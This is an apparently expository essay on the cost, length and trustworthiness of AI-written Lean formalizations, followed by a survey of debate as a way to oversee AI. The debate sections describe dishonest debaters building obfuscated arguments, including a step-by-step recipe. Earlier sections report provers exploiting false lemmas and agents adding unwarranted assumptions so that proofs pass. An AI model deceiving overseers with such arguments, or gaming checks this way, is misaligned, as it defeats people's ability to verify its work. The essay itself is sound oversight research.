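The length of a formal proof does not show how long it took to write. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005) that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a 40-hour week. Writing a good informal version took about half a day, so formalization multiplied the length by four but the time by ten.

Wiedijk's earlier *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* reached a similar figure from different data. It assumed 12 undergraduate subjects, 400 pages each, 3 kilobytes of text per page and a de Bruijn factor of 4. Past projects suggested 2.5 person-years per megabyte of formal text. Multiplying these gives about 140 person-years for 4,800 pages, or one and a half person-weeks per page.

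The effort needed for individual results varies enormously around averages like these. A textbook on complex variables may mention the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines. The theorem says that a loop that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. When Wiedijk wrote, Mizar users had spent about four person-years on it without finishing.

Someone who spends a day shortening a finished proof lowers its de Bruijn factor but adds a day to the total work. Failed attempts also take time but leave nothing in the final file.

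The estimate of 40 hours per textbook page is now mainly of historical interest. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) applies it to OpenAI's 166-page paper, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, and gets 132,800 hours. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The comparison favors the AI system, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time, not the total time of all the agents. Without the factor of 20, the estimate is 6,640 hours, which is still almost 400 times as long.

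### Where the extra length comes from

Authors leave out steps that a proof assistant needs. In one proof, Landau writes that not every number belongs to a certain set M, because y + 1 > y. The Automath version needs separate lines to turn y + 1 > y into "y + 1 is not at most y" and to derive a contradiction from the assumption that everything belongs to M. The finite topology paper states that several facts "are easily derived", and the formalizer has to derive them.

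Material missing from the library adds much more to formalize. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to formalize parts of the classification of finite simple groups. The project started with 357 pages from three books, and the citations led the agents to another 680 pages in twelve other sources.

The amount of code also depended heavily on how an author wrote. One eight-page section of a book by Bender and Glauberman took 4,009 lines of Lean, while an eight-page section of a book by Peterfalvi took 73,314. Bender and Glauberman mostly state each result with its own assumptions. Peterfalvi builds up assumptions over many pages, so the agents had to work out which earlier ones each result used. On average, the Bender–Glauberman sections needed about 1,450 lines per page and the first part of Peterfalvi's book about 4,300.

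Notation also makes formal proofs longer. On paper, the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits. Barendregt and Wiedijk give the version used in the proof assistant HOL, where f + g tends to l + m if f tends to l and g tends to m. A proof that uses this rule must first establish both limits, which an author would usually take for granted. Authors also define the same object in different ways, and someone has to prove that the definitions agree.

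AI agents often create duplicate definitions that they later have to reconcile. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project in which agents defined the same kind of partition three times in different chapters. The agents moved two of the chapters to a shared definition. In the third, about 8,000 lines already depended on the old definition, so the agents proved it equivalent to the shared one and kept both.

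Finally, agents write a lot of code that nobody shortens. A human team wrote about 40,000 lines of Rocq for the odd order theorem, or 150,000 with its supporting libraries. Nie and colleagues' agents wrote about 573,000 lines of Lean for the corresponding parts of the same two books. Line counts in different proof assistants are not strictly comparable, but formatting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

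### Two ratios for Fermat's Last Theorem

The de Bruijn factor of Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is either enormous or fairly ordinary, depending on which text counts as the original. Wiles's proof fills about 130 pages over two papers, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, and Anthropic gives the exact number as 129. But those papers cite a large literature, and the formal proof had to include every result it needed from that literature that was not already in Mathlib. Buzzard puts the amount formalized at thousands of pages.

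The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- The formal proof has 10.5 million lines, which leaves out generated boilerplate and Mathlib.
- A line of formal text has 33 characters, the average in an Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem that Barendregt and Wiedijk describe.
- A page of prose has 3 kilobytes of text, as in Wiedijk's estimate.
- The underlying literature has 5,000 pages, a round number chosen to stand for "thousands".

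| | Wiles's proof | Underlying literature |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 129 | 5,000 |
| Lines of Lean per page | About 81,000 | 2,100 |
| Length of Lean divided by length of prose | About 900 | About 23 |
| Elapsed time per page | About 2 hours | About 3 minutes |

The two ratios differ by a factor of 39 because 5,000 pages is 39 times as many as 129. The second ratio would be about 58 with 2,000 pages and about 12 with 10,000. These ratios use uncompressed text, so they are not directly comparable with Wiedijk's compressed values. Compression would probably reduce them.

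The first ratio measures how much Lean it took to check Wiles's papers, starting from what was in Mathlib. It is a poor measure of how much longer formal mathematics is than prose, because most of the Lean code formalizes other people's work. The second ratio compares more similar things, but it is probably too low because the code does not cover everything in those 5,000 pages. The agents proved Ribet's and Mazur's theorems only in the cases they needed, and Mathlib already contained some of the background.

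### Prices in 2026

Several projects have reported what AI formalization cost them, though they count in different ways:

| Project | Material | Lines of Lean per page | Tokens per page | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | A textbook of about 500 pages | 260 | 167 million | About $100,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 papers on optimization, 411 pages | 270 | 5.4 million | Not given |
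| Nie and colleagues | Group theory, 1,037 pages consulted | 960 | 62 million | Not given |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The 20 papers come from *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its token count excludes a final stage that shortens the proofs, and its agents could use a library of background results prepared in advance. Although the papers are all from one field, they needed from 84 to 680 lines per page.

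Meta's formalization of the algebraic combinatorics textbook took a week and cost about $200 a page. Gloeckle and colleagues estimated the total of $100,000 from token counts, assuming that the provider charges less when a model rereads the same text. Without that discount, the total would have been $430,000. Only about a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose work the system merged. About half went to agents abandoned after restarts, and some went to agents trying to prove exercises and cited theorems that the project did not need. The researchers think better organization could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10 without better models.

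Subscriptions make formalization look far cheaper. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, reports producing as many lines as the Meta project for about $100 in subscriptions, using a different proof assistant. Line counts are a weak basis for comparison, and a subscription's price may have little to do with the cost of the computing it covers. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran on a standard $200 subscription, cost about $5 per Putnam competition problem, and was also used to formalize the main theorems of seven research papers.

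Mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model can now formalize their own papers. Mitchell Taylor and a colleague formalized two of their joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026, and more than a dozen mathematicians in their community have since done the same. Liehr and colleagues provide a standard set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. Usage limits still matter. A programming-languages student who used Claude to formalize a paper wrote in UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) that the work would have been impossible without a Claude Max subscription, which somebody else paid for.

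Anthropic researchers used three such subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Anthropic has published the number of tokens its Fermat run produced, about six billion, but not the cost. A commenter on Hacker News multiplied this by $50 per million, the price of output from a comparable public model, and got about $300,000. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read. In the Meta project, output accounted for only about $14,000 of the $100,000 cost. If the proportion was similar for Fermat, the run would have cost about $2 million at public prices. Buzzard, whose project has a grant of £1 million over five years, wondered on Xena whether Anthropic had spent more than that. On these assumptions it did, but the model was internal and Anthropic's actual costs may have been quite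 different.

### Writing, compiling and reading

These prices cover only writing the Lean code, which happens once. Anyone who builds on a proof or checks it from the source also has to compile it. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib but is only about six times its length, so each line took roughly three times as long on average. Checking an exported proof can be much faster, as the Riemann hypothesis proof showed, but it does not help people who want to edit the code.

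People also still have to read the statements, even with better models. Four experts in optimization and Lean checked the 494 items that Bai and colleagues' system formalized, with two reading each paper. All 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`, but 21 statements did not match their papers. In one paper, 6 of the 24 items were wrong. Some errors arose because agents were allowed to add missing assumptions after repeatedly failing to prove a theorem. In one case, the agents assumed key facts that the paper's proof was supposed to establish.

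The Meta textbook's price per page does not include this kind of review. The team spot-checked the main statements and left most of the comparison with the book to AI reviewers. Its agents formalized 340 important definitions and theorems, and anyone who wanted to rely on all of them would have to pay people to read them.

The work of reading a formalization depends much less on its length than the work of writing or compiling it. A single theorem takes no more reading when its complete proof is longer, but a longer textbook has more statements to read. An overseer who wants one answer from a long proof therefore gains much more from easy formalization than someone who wants a reliable library.

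### When partial formalization is still worthwhile

If Mathlib covers the background to a proof, there is now little reason to leave half of it informal. Paying an expert to read the informal lemmas could easily cost more than having an AI system formalize them.

The main exception is a proof that depends on a large literature. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues normally formalize the new arguments in a paper and declare the results it cites as axioms, each linked to its source. They compare this to peer review, in which referees check a paper's own proofs but not those of every theorem it cites. Five of their seven formalizations depend on such axioms. Checking the papers this way also exposed a gap in a published proof. If someone later formalizes a cited result, the new theorem can replace the axiom after a check that the two statements match.

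Gloeckle and colleagues argue that routine formalization of research will first need a shared library, so that each new paper does not have to formalize its own foundations. They estimate that this library would cover 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks, which at $100,000 each would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, or perhaps a third to a tenth of that with the savings they expect. Until the library exists, assuming an old, widely used theorem and formalizing the new argument is often a sensible use of money, and in an AI-written proof the new argument is also the part that nobody has examined before.

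The time that experts need to check the Lean statements of the assumed theorems offsets part of the saving.

Authors may also want to formalize parts of a proof while they are still working on it. Taylor says that a typical paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations divides into five or six largely independent parts, and a mistake in one can undermine the rest. He and his colleagues formalize parts as they go and use these as checkpoints, so they can take bigger risks with the remaining argument.

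### The dispute over formalizing quickly

Anthropic presents fast formalization as a way to catch errors in the literature and reduce the work of referees, who could not otherwise keep up with AI-written mathematics. Buzzard broadly agreed in September 2026, writing that machines would reveal which papers rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts" but have no published proof.

A month later he was one of seven experienced formalizers who warned against formalizing everything as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write, "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it, for example to generalize the theorem or connect it with another field. They fear that a badly run effort would waste millions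 of dollars, discourage good research and set the field back for decades.

Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing in higher dimensions. While a team was formalizing it, Math, Inc. finished the formalization with its AI system. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, the system turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines of Lean. Avigad and colleagues report that the original team found this code harder to clean up than to replace, and threw it away. They also expect the Fermat code to have little lasting use.

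Buzzard's two positions are compatible. Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive library that people and AI systems can use together, and they do not oppose AI or large-scale formalization. They also accept that Lean settled a real question in the Navier–Stokes case, where mathematicians could make little sense of the written proof. Bad code matters much less when its only purpose is to show that a new theorem is true. Liehr and colleagues make the same distinction between verifying a single result and building a library, and their guide is mostly for people who want the former.

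The prediction of lasting harm is harder to assess. The sphere-packing code is one example from February 2026, and Taylor says AI-written Lean has improved dramatically since then. A poor formalization does not prevent anyone from writing a better one, though it may make the better one harder to fund or publish.

The warning is more convincing about definitions, because other people's statements depend on them. In Nie and colleagues' project, 6,016 declarations refer directly to one definition. The Meta agents wrote two incompatible definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging tables of numbers, and both were wrong. The agents proved the lemmas that were true even for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they recorded counterexamples but did not trace the problem to its source. People who build on such a library before somebody corrects it have to check its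 definitions themselves, which adds to the work that AI has reduced least.

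## Steps left informal and errors that are hard to locate

Assuming an old theorem takes less work than formalizing its proof, but someone must then judge whether the Lean statement is true. This is manageable for one assumption, but when a proof rests on hundreds, a single false one can invalidate the conclusion and be very hard to find. When an AI system writes the proof, it also selects which statements to leave unproved.

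### Three grades of node

The nodes of a blueprint differ in how much of each is in Lean, and so in what they leave for a reader to judge:

| What is in Lean | What the kernel checks | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and proof | The node's proof, and formal proofs that use the node | Nothing, if every step from the node to the headline theorem is also in Lean |
| Statement only | Formal proofs that use the node | Whether the Lean statement is true |
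| Neither | Nothing | Whether the prose statement is true, and whether each later step uses it correctly |

A node that exists only in prose requires the most judgment from the reader, because Lean cannot check a step that uses a statement not written in Lean. Even a fully formal node can lead to errors when a prose step relies on it, because the prose may use a stronger version than the one in Lean. This could happen with the derivative bound in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

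Some authors now tell readers which parts of a paper are in Lean. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. The code formalizes nearly every step of the paper's own argument but few of the results the paper cites. Formal proofs that depend on an unformalized result take it as a hypothesis. The notes accompanying the code list where the formal statements differ from the text. The human author checked the main definitions and statements.

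The theorem about least common multiples in Tao's project is a good example of a formal result that depends on a node stated in Lean but proved in prose. The complete version, in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026), is that the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70, from 81 to 96, from 125 to 148, or from 169 to 172. For n = 4, the least common multiple is 12, which is highly abundant because its divisors add up to 28, more than those of any smaller number. The project used estimates about primes for large n and computer calculation for the remaining cases. Lean has checked the whole theorem except for Dusart's 2018 estimate, which the proof assumes.

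This is about as favorable as a partial formalization gets, because the only step not formalized is proved in a published paper whose author was not trying to support this theorem.

The same project contains Lean statements of many other published results without proofs, and some of these statements were wrong. Tao reports that AI systems often exploited the errors. If an unproved lemma states an inequality that fails for n = 9, a prover can substitute n = 9, derive something like 1 ≤ 0, and from that prove any theorem. People usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when later, difficult results also became mysteriously easy. The AI systems were also good at finding simple counterexamples, but Tao describes attempts to search the whole repository for such mistakes as far from comprehensive.

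A prover that tries many routes is disproportionately likely to use a false lemma, because a false lemma makes its task easier.

### What OpenAI left informal in October 2026

The papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 vary just as much. The 722 papers address 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

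Published figures for Lean coverage differ slightly. On Xena, Buzzard estimates that around 45% of papers have some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but later in the same post he counts 290, or 40%. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results have a complete Lean certificate. They list this figure beside figures for problems, so the 42% could mean about 156 problems or about 303 papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, groups papers on the same problem into families and labels a family "Lean" if the repository has a formalization for it, so a labeled family may include papers without one. The number may also have changed, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalizations as it obtained them.

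The code never states the main theorem in about 38 of Buzzard's 290 papers. By his figures, the code does state it in 252 to 287 papers, or 35% to 40% of the release. For the other 435 to 470 papers, readers depend on prose for the main result.

Lech's conjecture is one such result. The code for that paper proves Corollary 5.4 but not the conjecture itself, which is still stated and proved only in prose. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalizations were complete and included whatever it had.

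Errors have already turned up among the prose proofs. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction that two others used. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The company warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The 17 known cases are a minimum, because readers had only a few days to read 722 papers.

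An error in one paper can affect others that rely on it. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. Four other papers cite the release's theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That theorem is formalized in Lean, with a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's zeta function, so the papers that cite it have a much firmer basis.

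AI reviews are not a reliable substitute for formalization in finding these errors. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) went through several independent AI reviews before GPT-5.6 Sol began formalizing it. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in two cases of the argument that the reviews had missed. The model repaired them, and after eight days almost the entire paper was in Lean. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions.

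### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

People could find all of these mistakes once they or their tools looked in the right place. AI safety researchers have described a worse case, in which people know that an argument is wrong but cannot locate the error.

Researchers encountered the problem of hard-to-locate errors while testing debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They break their arguments into smaller claims and focus on one they dispute, until they reach something the judge can decide. The researchers hoped that an honest debater would lead the judge to the faulty step, so that nobody had to read the rest.

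In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests in which people played both the judges and the debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as giving evasive answers or using ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They found no rule that stopped what they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer with a few flawed steps in it. Neither debater knew which steps were flawed, so the honest one could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

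An honest argument can look very similar to a dishonest one. The researchers drew one such pair as trees, and each tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An example from arithmetic shows how an argument can have this property. Suppose an AI system says 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90² is greater than 8,051. The system offers eight lemmas, each stating that 8,051 has no factor in a range of eleven numbers: 2 to 12, 13 to 23, and so on up to 79 to 89. If all eight are true, then 8,051 is prime, and Lean could check that implication.

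Seven of the lemmas are true. The last is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. But a computer can show that 8,051 is not prime without finding either factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is not 1.

With a number this small, anyone can test all 88 possible factors. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two primes. Tests like the one above still work quickly on numbers of that size, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Both debaters would know that one of the lemmas was false, but neither could identify it.

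The researchers did not think that this example would fool a judge for long, since an honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about arguments that look natural, and they believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied. Their method is roughly as follows:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
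2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim is substantial enough to support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Assert the claim, argue that the answer follows from it, and repeat.

After many rounds, a debater whose answer is wrong has many false claims that the other side has not been able to refute, and can easily derive the wrong answer from them without needing to know which claims are false.

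### Two hundred unproved lemmas

The probability that every informal node is true can fall sharply as the number of nodes grows. Suppose a main theorem depends on 200 informal nodes, each independently 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them hold is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With 10 nodes, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. To reach 0.90 with 200 nodes, a reader would have to be about 99.95% sure of each.

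For ten nodes, the answer is much the same without assuming independence. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 10%, so all ten hold with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. For 200 nodes, the separate chances add up to 200%, which gives no useful limit, so the probability that all of them hold could be anything from 0 to 0.99.

Independence is a poor assumption when the author of the proof chooses the nodes. If the theorem is false, exactly one of the 200 nodes is false, and nobody has any idea which, then a reader is right to give each node a 99.5% probability of being true. Multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent gives about a 37% chance that all 200 nodes are true, but the real chance is 0.

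This can happen without the AI system intending it. If a theorem is false and the system tries many ways of dividing up the proof, keeping the one in which a reviewer finds no mistake, it will tend to keep a version whose mistake the reviewer cannot see. The 99% figure may be quite accurate for lemmas of that general kind but provide very little information about lemmas that survived such a search.

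Reading a random sample does not help much either. If one of the 200 nodes is false, someone who checks 20 of them perfectly has a 10% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 20 nodes were false, the same sample would catch at least one false node in a wrong argument about 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano reach the same conclusion about debate. When the debaters cannot find flaws, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that neither kind of argument could justify many important decisions.

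### What machine-checked links add

In an ordinary debate, a claim may be false, or the claims may fail to support the conclusion. If every node has a Lean statement and the proof of the main theorem uses only those statements, the kernel rules out the second kind of error. A Lean statement also has a fixed meaning, although people can misread it. Barnes and Christiano had to handle ambiguity in their debates, so they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

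If Lean has checked that a theorem T follows from 200 unproved lemmas, and somebody then refutes T, at least one of the 200 Lean statements must be false. Anyone looking for the error can skip the proved lemmas and the reasoning that connects the lemmas to T. For example, if Lean has checked that the primality of 8,051 follows from eight unproved lemmas, a proof that 8,051 is not prime shows that at least one of the eight is false. Anyone who then proves seven of them has refuted the eighth.

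The original difficulty remains, because each of the 200 may be as hard to settle as whether a given range contains a factor of RSA-2048. This reasoning also assumes that someone has refuted T, whereas people mostly ask AI systems to prove things that nobody has settled. If nobody can refute T, there is no sign that the argument for it contains a fault, and T may even be true although the argument fails.

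People can still test the lemmas one at a time. Provers are good at this when a lemma has a small counterexample, as Tao found. They help much less when a lemma fails only for one enormous number or for an object that nobody has thought to construct.

### Prover–estimator debate

The most direct way to prevent obfuscation is to have the AI system write out every step of its reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a design called doubly-efficient debate, in which one system does this, its opponent points to a step that it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The honest side needs hardly more computing than the reasoning itself takes. However, an argument that is short for an AI system may be impossibly long when written in steps that a person can judge. A complete formal proof also spells out every step, but the kernel checks them all, so nobody has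 to point to the faulty one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a design in which the argument can stay mostly unexpanded. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake and only has to say how likely each claim is. A round works like this:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
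2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true, and may make it depend on the subclaims before it.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

In each round, a judge compares the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims with its earlier probability for the claim they support. If the earlier and later probabilities are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses points. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true. Later rounds are worth much more than earlier ones, so an honest prover can recover from any early losses.

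The design handles the eight lemmas about 8,051 because the estimator can give each lemma a probability of 7/8 and still reject the claim that all eight are true. To score heavily, the prover would have to pick a lemma on which the estimator is badly wrong, and it has no way to do that if neither system can locate the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with a comparable amount of computing can keep a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero, whatever the prover does.

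"Comparable" depends on the number of subclaims in each step, q, because the estimator's work in their theorem contains the factor 2²ᵠ. A step that lists all 200 lemmas would give a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, which has 121 digits, so a blueprint would have to arrange its nodes in layers, with a few in each step.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument. For small ε and ρ between 0 and 1, an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem uses ρ = ½. With ε = 0.01, if the probability of every subclaim falls from 1 to just over 0.99, the probability of the conclusion must fall by less than 0.005.

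Mathematical proofs usually need every step, and such arguments fail this test:

| Argument | Fall in the conclusion's probability | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| One lemma, which is needed | 0.010 | No |
| 10 lemmas, all needed | 0.096 | No |
| 200 lemmas, all needed | 0.87 | No |
| Three lemmas, any two of which are enough | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 200 steps, each with two alternative lemmas | 0.020 | No |
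| 200 steps, each with three alternative lemmas | 0.0002 | Yes |

Even if all 200 lemmas are true, a dishonest estimator can assign each a probability of 99% and the theorem a probability of 13%. These figures are consistent, so the honest prover can only object that the estimator is off by one percentage point on any one lemma. Arranging the lemmas in layers does not help if each layer still needs all of its parts.

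Barnes made the same point in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the work. She wrote that the definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. On a graph with 200 informal nodes, a dishonest prover would not win, but an honest prover with a correct proof might not either.

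The last row of the table suggests one way to repair the argument: finding several independent routes to each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence for each claim can make an unstable argument stable. Blueprints can record alternatives, as LEAP's AND-OR graphs do. But the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent, and three prose arguments by one AI model may well share a mistake. If the evidence is not independent, the guarantee of safety fails as well.

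Tao's project makes numerical proofs more robust in a simpler way. Many published tables had errors in the last digit because they were computed with approximate arithmetic. The project now weakens each bound by a safety margin, such as a factor of 1.01, and slowly increases the margin for results later in the argument, so a small error in one table no longer makes a lemma false. This works for estimates that can be weakened slightly without breaking the proof, but not for lemmas that have no numerical bound to weaken.

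The guarantee also assumes that the two AI systems have similar abilities. Irving wrote in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could construct arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

### How often this happens in practice

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why not, since the protocol stops dishonest arguments from winning. Barnes answered that she had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is safe, but it would also reject most long proofs.

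She was less sure that such arguments are common. She thought it plausible that the recipe from the original experiments would not work for every false claim. The honest debaters in those experiments may also have used poor tactics, such as relying too little on independent lines of evidence. But she did not expect every honest answer to have a short, stable argument, and mentioned translating a language without parallel texts as a likely exception.

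The experiments since then do not settle the question. Irving said they had been too weak to detect the problem, and that his group at the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to run more experiments with human participants and to build test questions for the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer very reliably, rather than a small but statistically significant improvement. Pfau suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. Such questions would test judgment about what makes a proof natural rather than whether it is correct.

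There is some reason for optimism in mathematics. Barnes distinguishes an argument for the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime from a proof that a primality test works, even though both can be long and need every step. For the proof, the debaters have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. Experts often have this kind of understanding of their field. It is an open question whether an AI system that writes proofs has it too, and whether it can show a reader that it does.

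The errors described above, from the sign error to the gaps in the equidistribution paper, look like ordinary slips, and people or AI systems found them. They are only weak evidence that obfuscation is rare in mathematics, because undetected errors can't be counted. Training AI systems against human or AI reviewers may also make obfuscated arguments more common. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged in the human experiments without anyone planning it.

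### Which nodes to formalize first

A project with limited resources should first give every node a Lean statement, even if its proof stays in prose. Until a node has one, the kernel cannot check the steps that use it, and there may be many more gaps than the project has listed. The project should also have a prover try to refute each statement, which takes little effort, before trying to prove any of them.

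The separate doubts about the remaining nodes are a rough guide to which to formalize first. When a theorem needs all of its informal nodes, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these doubts. It therefore makes sense to start with the nodes that remove the most doubt per dollar. For example, formalizing five lemmas with a 1% doubt each, at $50 a lemma, costs $250 and removes as much doubt as spending $5,000 to formalize one lemma with a 5% doubt.

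These estimates should not rest on how plausible a lemma looks if the AI system that wrote the proof also chose the lemma. A lemma invented for the argument deserves more doubt than a published theorem, such as Dusart's estimate, that others have examined for their own reasons. Published results can also be wrong. Tao's project found errors in the literature, though most were minor. Lemmas that nobody can test on examples belong near the top of the list, because a counterexample search is least likely to expose a fault in them.

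The number of later nodes that use a lemma does not affect this order, since one false lemma is enough to undermine the theorem however few nodes cite it. That number does affect how much work a repair takes. *FormalTCS* (2026), a test of AI systems on research in theoretical computer science, includes "repair-radius minimization" in its instructions for writing blueprints. The AI system must isolate uncertain steps in small declarations with as few dependents as possible, so that correcting one breaks little else. It must also not fill gaps in the source, which keeps them visible.

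A reader can stop formalizing when the estimated chances of error in the remaining informal nodes add up to an acceptable total. Ten nodes with a 1% chance of error each leave at most a 10% chance that any of them is false, even if the author chose them badly or dishonestly, as long as the estimates are right. If an AI system selected the nodes, the reader has to check each one closely enough to justify its estimate, and a person is far more likely to do that for ten nodes than for 200.

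## How much a weak overseer can check

Once every node of a blueprint has a Lean proof, a reader only has to judge the main theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. This is the best case for a weak overseer, because someone who could not find or follow a proof may still be able to read what it proves.

### The claim and its strongest case

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a claim C, written in ordinary mathematics, is true. An AI system supplies a Lean statement S and a formal proof of it. The overseer runs a checker on the proof, then reads S and any definitions that trusted people have not already vetted, and accepts C if S means the same thing. If the overseer accepts a false claim this way, either the checker accepted a proof of a false statement or the overseer misread S. Therefore:

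```
chance of accepting a false C
    ≤ chance that the checker fails + chance that the overseer misreads S
```

The claim is that both chances can be small for a weak overseer, who can read only a limited amount of formal text, no matter how strong the prover is or what it intends.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far such checking can go. Alpöge credited the decisive idea in the proof to Claude and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Even the author could not vouch for the proof, and mathematicians accepted it because of the checks. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how anyone found it.

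Computer scientists study similar situations as interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover. A protocol is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted with more than a small probability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person can soundly verify a language model's claims. The number of rounds must be limited, and the person must carry out each check correctly with at least a stated probability, whatever the model answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that an AI verifier does not automatically meet such conditions.

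With Lean, the overseer has only one such check left, reading S. If the overseer wrote S before the prover started, the overseer's chance of misreading it is the same for every prover. If the prover wrote S, a strong prover could look for a version that this overseer will misread.

### How well people read formal statements

The most discouraging experiment used temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen when, rather than Lean. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of temporal-logic rules for a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so answering yes every time would have scored about 50%.

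Participants tended to approve the rules, so they did well on valid sets and badly on sets that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and translating the symbols into English did not reliably help. This task is harder than comparing a Lean statement with a sentence, because people had to work out what the rules implied on a game board. But the tendency to approve would be just as dangerous in an overseer.

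Students did much better with statements about their own work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Another model then translates the Lean back into English without seeing what the student wrote. In a study of 23 students in a linear algebra course, none of whom could write Lean proofs, the students agreed with experts on 87% of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and 83% of those it had not.

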